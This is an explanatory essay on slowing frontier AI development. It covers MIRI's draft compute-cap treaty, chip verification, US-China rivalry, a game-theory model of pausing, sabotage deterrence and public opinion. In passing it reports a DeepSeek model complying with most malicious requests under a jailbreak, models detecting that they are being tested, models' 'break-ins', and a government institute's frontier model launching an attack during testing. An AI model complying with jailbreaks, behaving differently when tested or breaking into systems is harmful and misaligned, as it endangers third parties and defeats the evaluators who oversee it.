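Drafts of such an agreement go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has since worked out the idea in much more detail. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would stop AI from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

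The draft sorts training runs by how many arithmetic operations they use:

- Above 10^24 operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only training methods from an approved list.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train freely.

A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of older models.

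These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit training operations instead and leave a wide margin.

The limits would have little effect unless governments knew where the chips were. Each country would have 120 days to find and start monitoring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes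 about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits, but China's growing chip industry is harder to monitor from outside.

Inside a data centre, inspectors could use cameras, measure how much power the chips draw, and rerun some of the declared work to check whether the results match. They could also limit what the chips can do. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than answering users' questions does, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent training but still let them answer questions. Chips that report securely on their own use would require fewer visits, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five years to develop.

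The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. A surprise inspection would need the council's approval, so either country could veto one on its own territory. Either could also veto a formal finding that it was in breach. Each would have to rely on its own spies and satellites to detect the other's violations.

If a country broke the agreement, the council could order extra monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could hack, seize or bomb the facilities involved without a council vote, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Each superpower could therefore act if the other cheated. But that would mean attacking a country with nuclear weapons, and the threat may not be believable for anything short of an obvious attempt to build superintelligence.

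A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and building bombs. They also concede that no government wanted a halt in 2025. A halt, they say, would hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead, and mean giving up useful AI.

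### Would anyone notice a secret project?

The draft's assumptions about chip speed let us estimate how long a hidden group of chips would take to exceed the limit, or to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold above which California's law covers a model. The middle column gives Scher and colleagues' own judgements.

| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | Could other countries find them? | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
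|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No need, since the draft allows them | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Yes | 3 hours | 12 days |

A very small secret project could break the limit but would be far too slow to compete with today's leading developers. A very large one would be hard to hide because it needs buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Even without a government's spies, the private research group Epoch AI estimated the power and computing capacity of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, partly from satellite images (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026). The dangerous range is about 1,000 to 10,000 chips, where a project might escape notice and still train a strong model within a year or two.

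Such a site would be harder to find if a government helped hide it, so the draft relies on people as well as satellites. Inspectors could interview researchers and check where they work, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies. That is few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if several hundred of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town.

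Nuclear treaties show that rivals will accept intrusive checks. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities and has over 1,400 cameras, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hundreds of on-site inspections under START I. But START I took nine years of intermittent talks, which would be a very long time in AI. AI would also be harder to inspect, because nuclear inspectors look for particular materials, while the same AI chips can do permitted and forbidden work on the same day.

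### What if AI keeps improving during the halt?

A cap on computing power gets weaker as people find better ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. It would then fit under the cap, and somebody with 16 unmonitored chips could train it in two years. If methods improved twice as fast, the model would fit under the cap in about two years instead of four.

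Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own, according to the same estimate.

For this reason the draft also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips, which is probably its most controversial part. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but argue that limiting chips alone would only shift progress from hardware to software. They admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might go unnoticed. A partial ban could still slow progress greatly, because most researchers obey the law and few could raise money for illegal work.

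A larger problem has appeared since the draft was written. The draft controls the training of new models much more tightly than the use of existing ones, because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Today's models do speed up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic. A country that stopped training today would still have systems that can do AI research, and could secretly use them to look for better methods.

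Inspectors would struggle to detect this. They can tell training from ordinary use by the traffic between chips, but a model improving an algorithm looks much the same from outside as one fixing a customer's software. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to read the models' work, which no company or army would welcome. If inspectors can't be sure that chips are being used only for permitted work, the draft requires the operator to switch them off. That would be effective, but it would also cut off the customers whose access the draft is supposed to protect. A halt has therefore become harder to verify in the year since MIRI proposed it, and will become harder still if governments wait.

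### Would slowing down hand the lead to Beijing?

In the United States, the most common argument against slowing down is that China wouldn't. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) gives a detailed version, arguing that whoever builds the most capable AI will shape the rules for using it, and that the Chinese Communist Party would use it for automated repression and military power. In its first scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. In its second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheap enough to spread around the world, and already used by China's army and cyber forces.

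Anthropic thinks the United States can secure the longer lead if it stops chip smuggling, Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. All three measures would also benefit Anthropic commercially by holding back its competitors.

The paper also argues that a close race would be less safe, because companies would skip tests and governments would be afraid to regulate. Chinese developers are also less careful by some measures. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

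China is short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Inner Mongolian site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s in November 2026, and expects it to reach about 141,000 by early 2028. An analysis that Anthropic cites projected that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's.

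Chinese models nevertheless trail American ones by only seven months on average. Smuggled chips, rented chips, distillation and the skill of Chinese researchers partly explain this. The size of the lead also depends on American policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. But on 16 November Washington restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

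A lead of 12 to 24 months would be about as long as the slowdown Amodei called for in September, so the United States could in principle slow down that much on its own without falling behind. People who want to beat China and people who want to slow AI could therefore both support tighter chip controls. But *2028* describes a lead that keeps growing as American models help build better ones, and it doesn't propose using that lead to slow down.

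Chinese officials noticed that Amodei's essay called for both cooperating with China and containing it. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The complaint was partly propaganda, but it has substance, because Amodei was asking China to join a slowdown while the United States tried to keep China behind.

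MIRI's draft should suit Beijing better because it would give China an equal vote, stop the United States from pulling further ahead and let China buy chips for permitted uses. Those same terms would make it much harder for Washington to accept. President Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown in September by describing them as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

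It is uncertain how much Beijing wants superintelligence. The China analyst Rebecca Arcesati writes in *China's AI Strategy* that China's leaders seem to prefer putting AI to practical use over a costly pursuit of superintelligence. If so, they would give up less than Americans would under a ban on superintelligence. But the head of Alibaba has announced a plan to build superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

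Other writers reject the premise that winning is worth the risk. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the countries developing AI to cities dragging wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get one first. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The other cities' hurry doesn't show that hurrying is wise, or that their behaviour can't be changed. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that even a country that kept control of its AI might not be able to dominate the others, so winning may be worth less than people assume.

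Grace's horse comparison leaves open whether developers would keep control of very capable AI, and the dispute over China depends largely on the answer. If they are likely to keep control, it matters a great deal whether the Chinese Communist Party gets such AI first, and the comparison does little to answer Anthropic's argument. If they are likely to lose control, a disaster would be equally bad for both countries whether it began in China or the United States. Most people in the field think both dangers are real, so they have to weigh one against the other.

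### When would two countries choose to stop?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model these two dangers together. Two self-interested states each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races is more likely to get there first, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control, which would be a catastrophe for both states. A state that pauses takes no such risk.

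The result depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence, and how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues call the last of these *C*, and give a safe victory a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of −*C*. If the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0, so a *C* of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as far below defeat as defeat is below victory.

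Take two equal states in a race where the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82% in one of the cases the paper illustrates. Its expected result is then

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*),

which falls below 0.5 once *C* is greater than about 1.6. Above that point, neither state would break a joint pause. If a state expects its rival to race, however, it needs a much greater fear of catastrophe before it would rather pause. The paper's formulas give the following outcomes for equal states, and for a pair in which the leader would win 88% of the time if both behaved alike:

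| Outcome | What the states do | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the other state races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Pausing is easier when winning is worth less relative to losing. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two limits for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the race.

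The model only partly supports Anthropic's claim that talks with China go best when the United States is far ahead. A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause, and if both sides fear catastrophe enough, they no longer need to trust each other. But the state that is behind will join a pause only if *C* reaches 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two states are equal. If China feared catastrophe only moderately, it would use an American pause to catch up.

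Many people would put human extinction far above 8.9 on this scale, so the model seems to make a moratorium look easy. One reason is that even when both states in the model pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely and takes the prize. Under MIRI's treaty, it might be decades before anyone got the prize, which would make stopping less attractive, especially to a leader who expected to win.

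In the model, the danger is also a known fact, whereas real governments act on what they believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the international summits of 2023 and 2024. But that fear won't change a country's choice unless its president shares it, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed it. If leaders thought that racing carried a 5% risk, equal states would need a *C* of about 2.9 to keep up a joint pause. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

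Even with those reservations, the model counts against the claim that self-interest always forces countries to race. It also suggests that verification would matter most in the Trust outcome, where both countries would rather pause together and proof that the other has stopped could determine whether they do.

### Narrower deals

So far, the United States and China have agreed only to communicate about AI. At a summit in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* notes that neither government had explained what counts as an incident or which agency would use the channel. The Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, called for AI to stay under human control. Trump said that the United States was "not going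 to be putting on brakes" and was ahead by a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The next steps were also small. Before Trump and Xi met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed at the meeting that people should always be involved in major military decisions.

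None of this slows AI development, but it resembles the early stages of the path to a halt that Scher and colleagues outline. The two countries would begin with hotlines and joint declarations. Each would then tell the other where its large data centres are and give notice before a major training run. Binding limits would come only after the two had tested ways to verify compliance.

Shared testing might make a pause more likely. If Chinese and American officials ran the same tests and saw the same alarming behaviour, both might come to fear a catastrophe more, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, greater fear of catastrophe moves states towards a pause. The tests could also mislead, since models often detect that they are being tested, and a reassuring result would give both governments a reason to continue development.

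A limit on recursive self-improvement would go further. The two governments could let companies train and sell new models but restrict the use of those models to build their successors. They could, for instance, adopt an international version of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed for American law. This should be easier to accept than a halt because it would slow the process that worries people most but barely affect customers.

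Scher and colleagues judge it much harder to prove that an existing model isn't being used for forbidden research than to detect the training of a new one. Inspectors would need to see how each leading company in the United States and China uses its best models internally every day. METR's staff at Anthropic have something like this access, but only because the company allows it, and Chinese officials would get much less.

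Arms control negotiators have faced the same difficulty. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. By that logic, governments would start by agreeing to give notice of large training runs, which they can partly confirm from power use and satellite images, and address recursive self-improvement later. The drawback is that recursive self-improvement may be the more urgent danger.

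### Threatening sabotage

Countries that can't agree on limits might still restrain each other by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might first hack its training runs, then bomb its data centres if that failed. Each state would expect this and hold back.

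The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed. This kind of deterrence has an advantage over a treaty because it requires no inspectors or trust. It could restrain a government that doesn't care about losing control of AI, provided it wants to protect its data centres.

States have sabotaged dangerous projects before. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer virus to wreck Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. A strike by the United States or China on a data centre in the other country could start a much larger war.

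AI also gives rivals less warning than a nuclear arsenal does, because they can see a data centre but can't easily see that the models inside have begun to improve themselves. If they attack too early, they start a conflict over ordinary commercial work, but if they wait, the developer may already have copied the finished model to other sites. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to hide its chips and bury its data centres, which would make any later treaty harder to verify.

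*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI paper, examines how likely such a standoff is and how countries could make it more stable. MIRI's proposed treaty relies on a similar threat as a last resort. Under the treaty, though, each country would at least know in advance which training runs could provoke an attack, and would have a way to prove that it wasn't running one.

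## Why do some observers think no clearly better arrangement is easy to reach?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, would like the world to pause AI development, and he helped write a plan for how the United States and China could do it. But he thinks careful companies should keep racing in the meantime. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) criticises people who want worried companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". If governments can't agree on a global pause in time, he wants the careful companies to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can pause together just before superintelligence and use their joint lead for safety research. He calls this plan dangerous, but adds that "it's hard to think of a better one".

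Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who worked on national security, describes a more resigned version of this view in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, where people believe that somebody will eventually invent any technology that can exist. They therefore dismiss an indefinite pause as impractical and hope only to slow development a little. Even CA23 grants that Anthropic's strategy, though flawed, is one of very few plans that anyone has laid out in full.

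Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. An alternative has to be safer than the present competition once it is running.
2. The people who could bring it about need reasons to agree to it.
3. Trying for it must not make the world more dangerous on the way, or if the attempt only half succeeds.
4. No known alternative clearly meets all of these conditions.

If the premises are true, no clearly better arrangement is easy to reach. But a better one might still exist, and it might be worth attempting even if it is hard to reach.

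### Would the alternatives be safer?

Most people in this debate think slower development would be better. Alexander thinks a global pause would give humanity its best chance of survival, and in Gan's model a common speed limit removes most of the risk.

A single project is more disputed. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam prefers several competing laboratories because he considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction.

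Government control wouldn't prevent accidents either. Britain set up its AI Security Institute to help ward off AI attacks on outsiders, but the institute accidentally launched one while testing a frontier model, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even a well-run halt would be an improvement. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. If they are right, drastic measures to prevent an uncontrollable superintelligence would "make things much worse", because the real problems would be familiar ones such as inequality.

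### Who would have to agree?

No company wants to slow down first, because every week of restraint gives rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers, as Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

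Investors add to the pressure against slowing down. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and buildings could reach 2.5% of American GDP next year, so a real slowdown would hurt many people who don't work for AI companies.

Scientists have restrained themselves before, as in 1975, when biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions for research that combined DNA from different organisms. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that "commercial rivals rarely hold back", and gives the Boeing 737 Max as an example. Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations while trying to catch up with Airbus, and people died in the crashes that followed.

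The table compares the main arrangements. The times are rough guesses based on precedents. Intelsat's first agreement took two years, the START I nuclear treaty took nine, and Illinois's first compulsory audits will come about 18 months after the governor signed the law.

| Arrangement | Who must consent | Time needed | Effect on the incentive to race | Who ends up with power | What happens if it fails |
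|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present competition | Nobody | None | Leaves it strong | A few companies | Somebody builds a dangerous system in a hurry |
| Voluntary slowdown | Every developer near the front, and probably antitrust officials | Months | Weakens it if the companies can check on each other | The same companies | Companies outside the deal catch up |
| Binding national rules | Legislators and the president | One to three years | Weakens it at home but not abroad | Regulators and the evaluators they rely on | Weak rules reassure the public, or foreign rivals catch up |
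| Single national project | The president and Congress, and the companies unless the government takes them over | Two years or more | Ends it at home and may strengthen it abroad | The president and the project's managers | One government has powerful AI and nobody can check it |
| International project | The United States and its main allies | Two years or more | Ends it among the members | Mostly the United States | Members run secret projects of their own |
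| Global halt | The United States, China and the countries that make advanced chips | Several years | Removes most of it while verification works | The American and Chinese governments | Whoever cheats takes the lead |

The arrangements that would do the most to reduce racing need the consent of governments that are now competing. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Alexander worked on, would have the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years. A Semafor columnist wrote in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" because it relied on leaders putting aside politics and greed.

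The companies are more likely than the governments to agree to slow down. Four of their leaders have endorsed a slower pace, and their main obstacle may be a lack of assurance that the others would slow down too. President Trump, by contrast, doesn't want a slowdown. Smaller developers may also object. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded Cohere, asks why a handful of dominant Silicon Valley companies should set safety standards for the whole world.

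### How a partial success could backfire

If campaigners hoping for a worldwide halt to AI development persuaded Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to stop, but Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers carried on, less careful companies would lead the field within months.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 5% under a worldwide halt, 25% if careful companies lead a race and 50% if careless ones do. If there is now a 10% chance of a halt, the total risk is

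0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 25% = 23%.

If the careful companies stop for good and this triples the chance of a halt to 30%, the total risk becomes

0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 50% = 36.5%.

The campaign would have tripled the chance of a halt but still made the world more dangerous. To avoid increasing the danger, it would have had to raise the chance of a halt to at least 60%.

But if careful companies carry a risk of 45%, barely lower than careless ones, the total risk starts at 41%, and the campaign breaks even with only a 20% chance of a halt. Alexander and his critics disagree mainly about how much safer careful companies are. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25%, and thinks a really good version of his plan would work at least 90% of the time. Mowshowitz reports in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild"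 to expect anyone to solve alignment in a lead of six to 12 months.

A company could also pause temporarily. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one company announce a halt to its capability research, move the staff to safety and product work, and invite others to join. If they don't, it resumes training. In the invented example, suppose a failed pause raises the risk under careful leaders only from 25% to 27%, because it uses up part of their lead. The pause would then need to raise the chance of a worldwide halt from 10% to about 18% to avoid increasing the overall risk.

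Irving sees a difficulty in his own proposal. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really followed, and companies do not usually act on that kind of evidence. The company might also find reasons to resume early.

Mowshowitz concedes that Alexander's fallback would suffer if every careful company stopped for good, but he doubts that smaller steps do any harm. Jacob Coxon's resignation supports this view, since it helped start the public argument about slowing down and Anthropic lost only one employee. Mowshowitz also agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well not happen, and that much of humanity's chance therefore depends on the fallback. They disagree about how much campaigning the fallback can withstand.

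### What do Americans want?

Most Americans would support slowing down. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Roughly eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

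Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, while 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The wording of a question can change these numbers a good deal, but Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five good surveys with different questions and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them.

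Few Americans want AI development to stop completely, though, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most also want the United States to develop AI faster than China, the same difficult combination that Amodei wants. They may care more about safety than about the race, since slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought competing with China was highly important.

Public support for slowing AI hasn't been enough so far. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Three years later, no American law limits the speed of AI development.

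Politicians now expect AI to affect elections. In an exit poll at the November midterms, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats winning in places such as Texas and Ohio after campaigning against data centres. But legislators can respond to these voters by restricting data centres or protecting jobs, and neither would necessarily slow the development of the most capable models.

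### Developers help to decide what is possible

Max Tegmark blames AI companies for the race they say they are trapped in. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios in March (*Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*). He argues that they stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Vox reported, for example, that OpenAI publicly called for regulation while lobbying the European Union to weaken its rules.

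This year people in the industry also spent heavily on elections, on both sides. Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in OpenAI, wants light federal rules. Public First started months later to oppose it. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results:

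| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Stricter rules | Light federal rules |
| Prominent donors | Dario Amodei | Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen |
| Spending on the midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Winning candidates | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks put more than two-fifths of their primary spending into a single race in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost that race even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him.

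His defeat may have hurt the winners. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to close general elections. The networks couldn't reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

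Individual donors spent far more. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas. These donors care about many issues besides AI. Still, Musk endorsed a slowdown in September while spending money to elect Republicans, even though the Republican president rejects one.

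Regulation is also easier to block than to pass. A new federal law has to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and survive a possible veto, and opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. This supports the view that no clearly better arrangement is easy to reach, but the developers could make a law easier to pass by campaigning for it together.

Anthropic has campaigned for regulation more than its rivals have, and it also influences what legislators think is possible. Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its models' break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. The company later backed away from that claim. Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of decisions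 that had cost Anthropic money, including its refusal to sell to companies based in China.

Tegmark's charge is at least partly accurate about the past. A treaty with China is no easier to sign as a result, but a company that says regulation is impossible has a weaker excuse if its own executives pay to prevent it.

### Political forecasts go out of date

Alexander recalls that until about 2023, people who worked on AI safety generally thought a global pause was very unlikely. After ChatGPT alarmed the public, they decided the chances were better than they had expected. Amodei also changed his mind about slowing down. In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz describes finding people both terrified and hopeful at The Curve, a conference in October 2026. A year earlier, he had thought the situation there was grim, with a government determined to prevent safety measures and companies determined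 to move as fast as they could.

In July 2026 Sriram Krishnan, who was leaving his job as a White House adviser on AI, said that an agency able to hold up new models was "never, never going to happen under President Trump", according to Mowshowitz in *AI #176 Part 2*. His prediction failed almost immediately. By August the administration was briefing companies on its pre-release review, which can hold up a model even if it isn't called licensing.

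Governments' attitudes can also reverse. The international AI summits began with a focus on safety and have increasingly turned to business, as Axios notes. A frightening incident could lead governments to cooperate, or a Chinese breakthrough could persuade the US government to speed up AI development.

Small laws can make larger ones possible. Tegmark sees unusual agreement between left and right about the harm chatbots may do to children. He thinks a law requiring companies to test whether their models encourage self-harm would break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated" and lead to broader tests. Even as a partial success, such a law would help, because it wouldn't give anyone the lead.

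Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Alexander's plan is in practice the same as cruder calls for American dominance. Both rest on the reasoning that AI is dangerous, so the good side must build it first. A Chinese developer could reason the same way, and if every developer does, they will all race. Buterin would rather people act in ways that would still be good if their opponents copied them.

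Alexander's plan differs from a plain race because its companies would stop near the end, but rivals can't see that intention. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that would rather slow down may race because they expect the others to race. An influential writer or company head who says publicly that a slowdown is unrealistic makes that expectation more common.

The better defence of Alexander is that he wants people to work for a global pause and also prepare for its failure. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* in March, he complained that debates about pausing kept getting stuck on the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral. Much of the work towards a joint pause, such as developing ways to verify it, doesn't require any careful company to give up its lead. A low chance of success is a poor reason to avoid such work, because failure would leave the world about as dangerous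 as before.

### Preparing society for dangerous AI

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they don't assume it will end in superintelligence. They argue that people and organisations adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and that their rate of adaptation will set the pace of change. They think many heads of AI companies and the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake of treating model capability as nearly the only thing that matters.

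Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions so that people can use AI well and withstand its failures. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They want to know whether regulators could test drugs faster without making them less safe.

They recommend many kinds of defence against AI's dangers and call resilience "the most neglected component today". A resilient society limits the harm when something goes wrong, whoever built the AI. Software companies could use AI to fix flaws before attackers find them, hospitals could keep working during a cyberattack, and health agencies could detect a new disease early. These defences matter more if capable models remain widely available, as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

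Resilience does well on the conditions that the other proposals fail to meet. A hospital can secure its network without the agreement of OpenAI or the Chinese government, and a half-finished programme still protects some people. Resilience also helps whether superintelligence is three years away or thirty. It wouldn't make developers any less eager to race, but it could go ahead alongside any of the arrangements in the table.

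How far society can rely on it depends partly on how soon AI can do AI research. Kapoor and colleagues think AI is much better at tasks whose answers people can easily check than at open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, fits this pattern, because mathematicians can check a proof. But METR's findings at Anthropic suggest AI is already speeding up research a great deal by helping human researchers, who can do the open-ended parts themselves.

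Resilience would also be slow to build if, as its proponents argue, organisations are slow to change. Hospitals, utilities and governments would take time to put defences in place, and a criminal with an open-weight model could act before they did.
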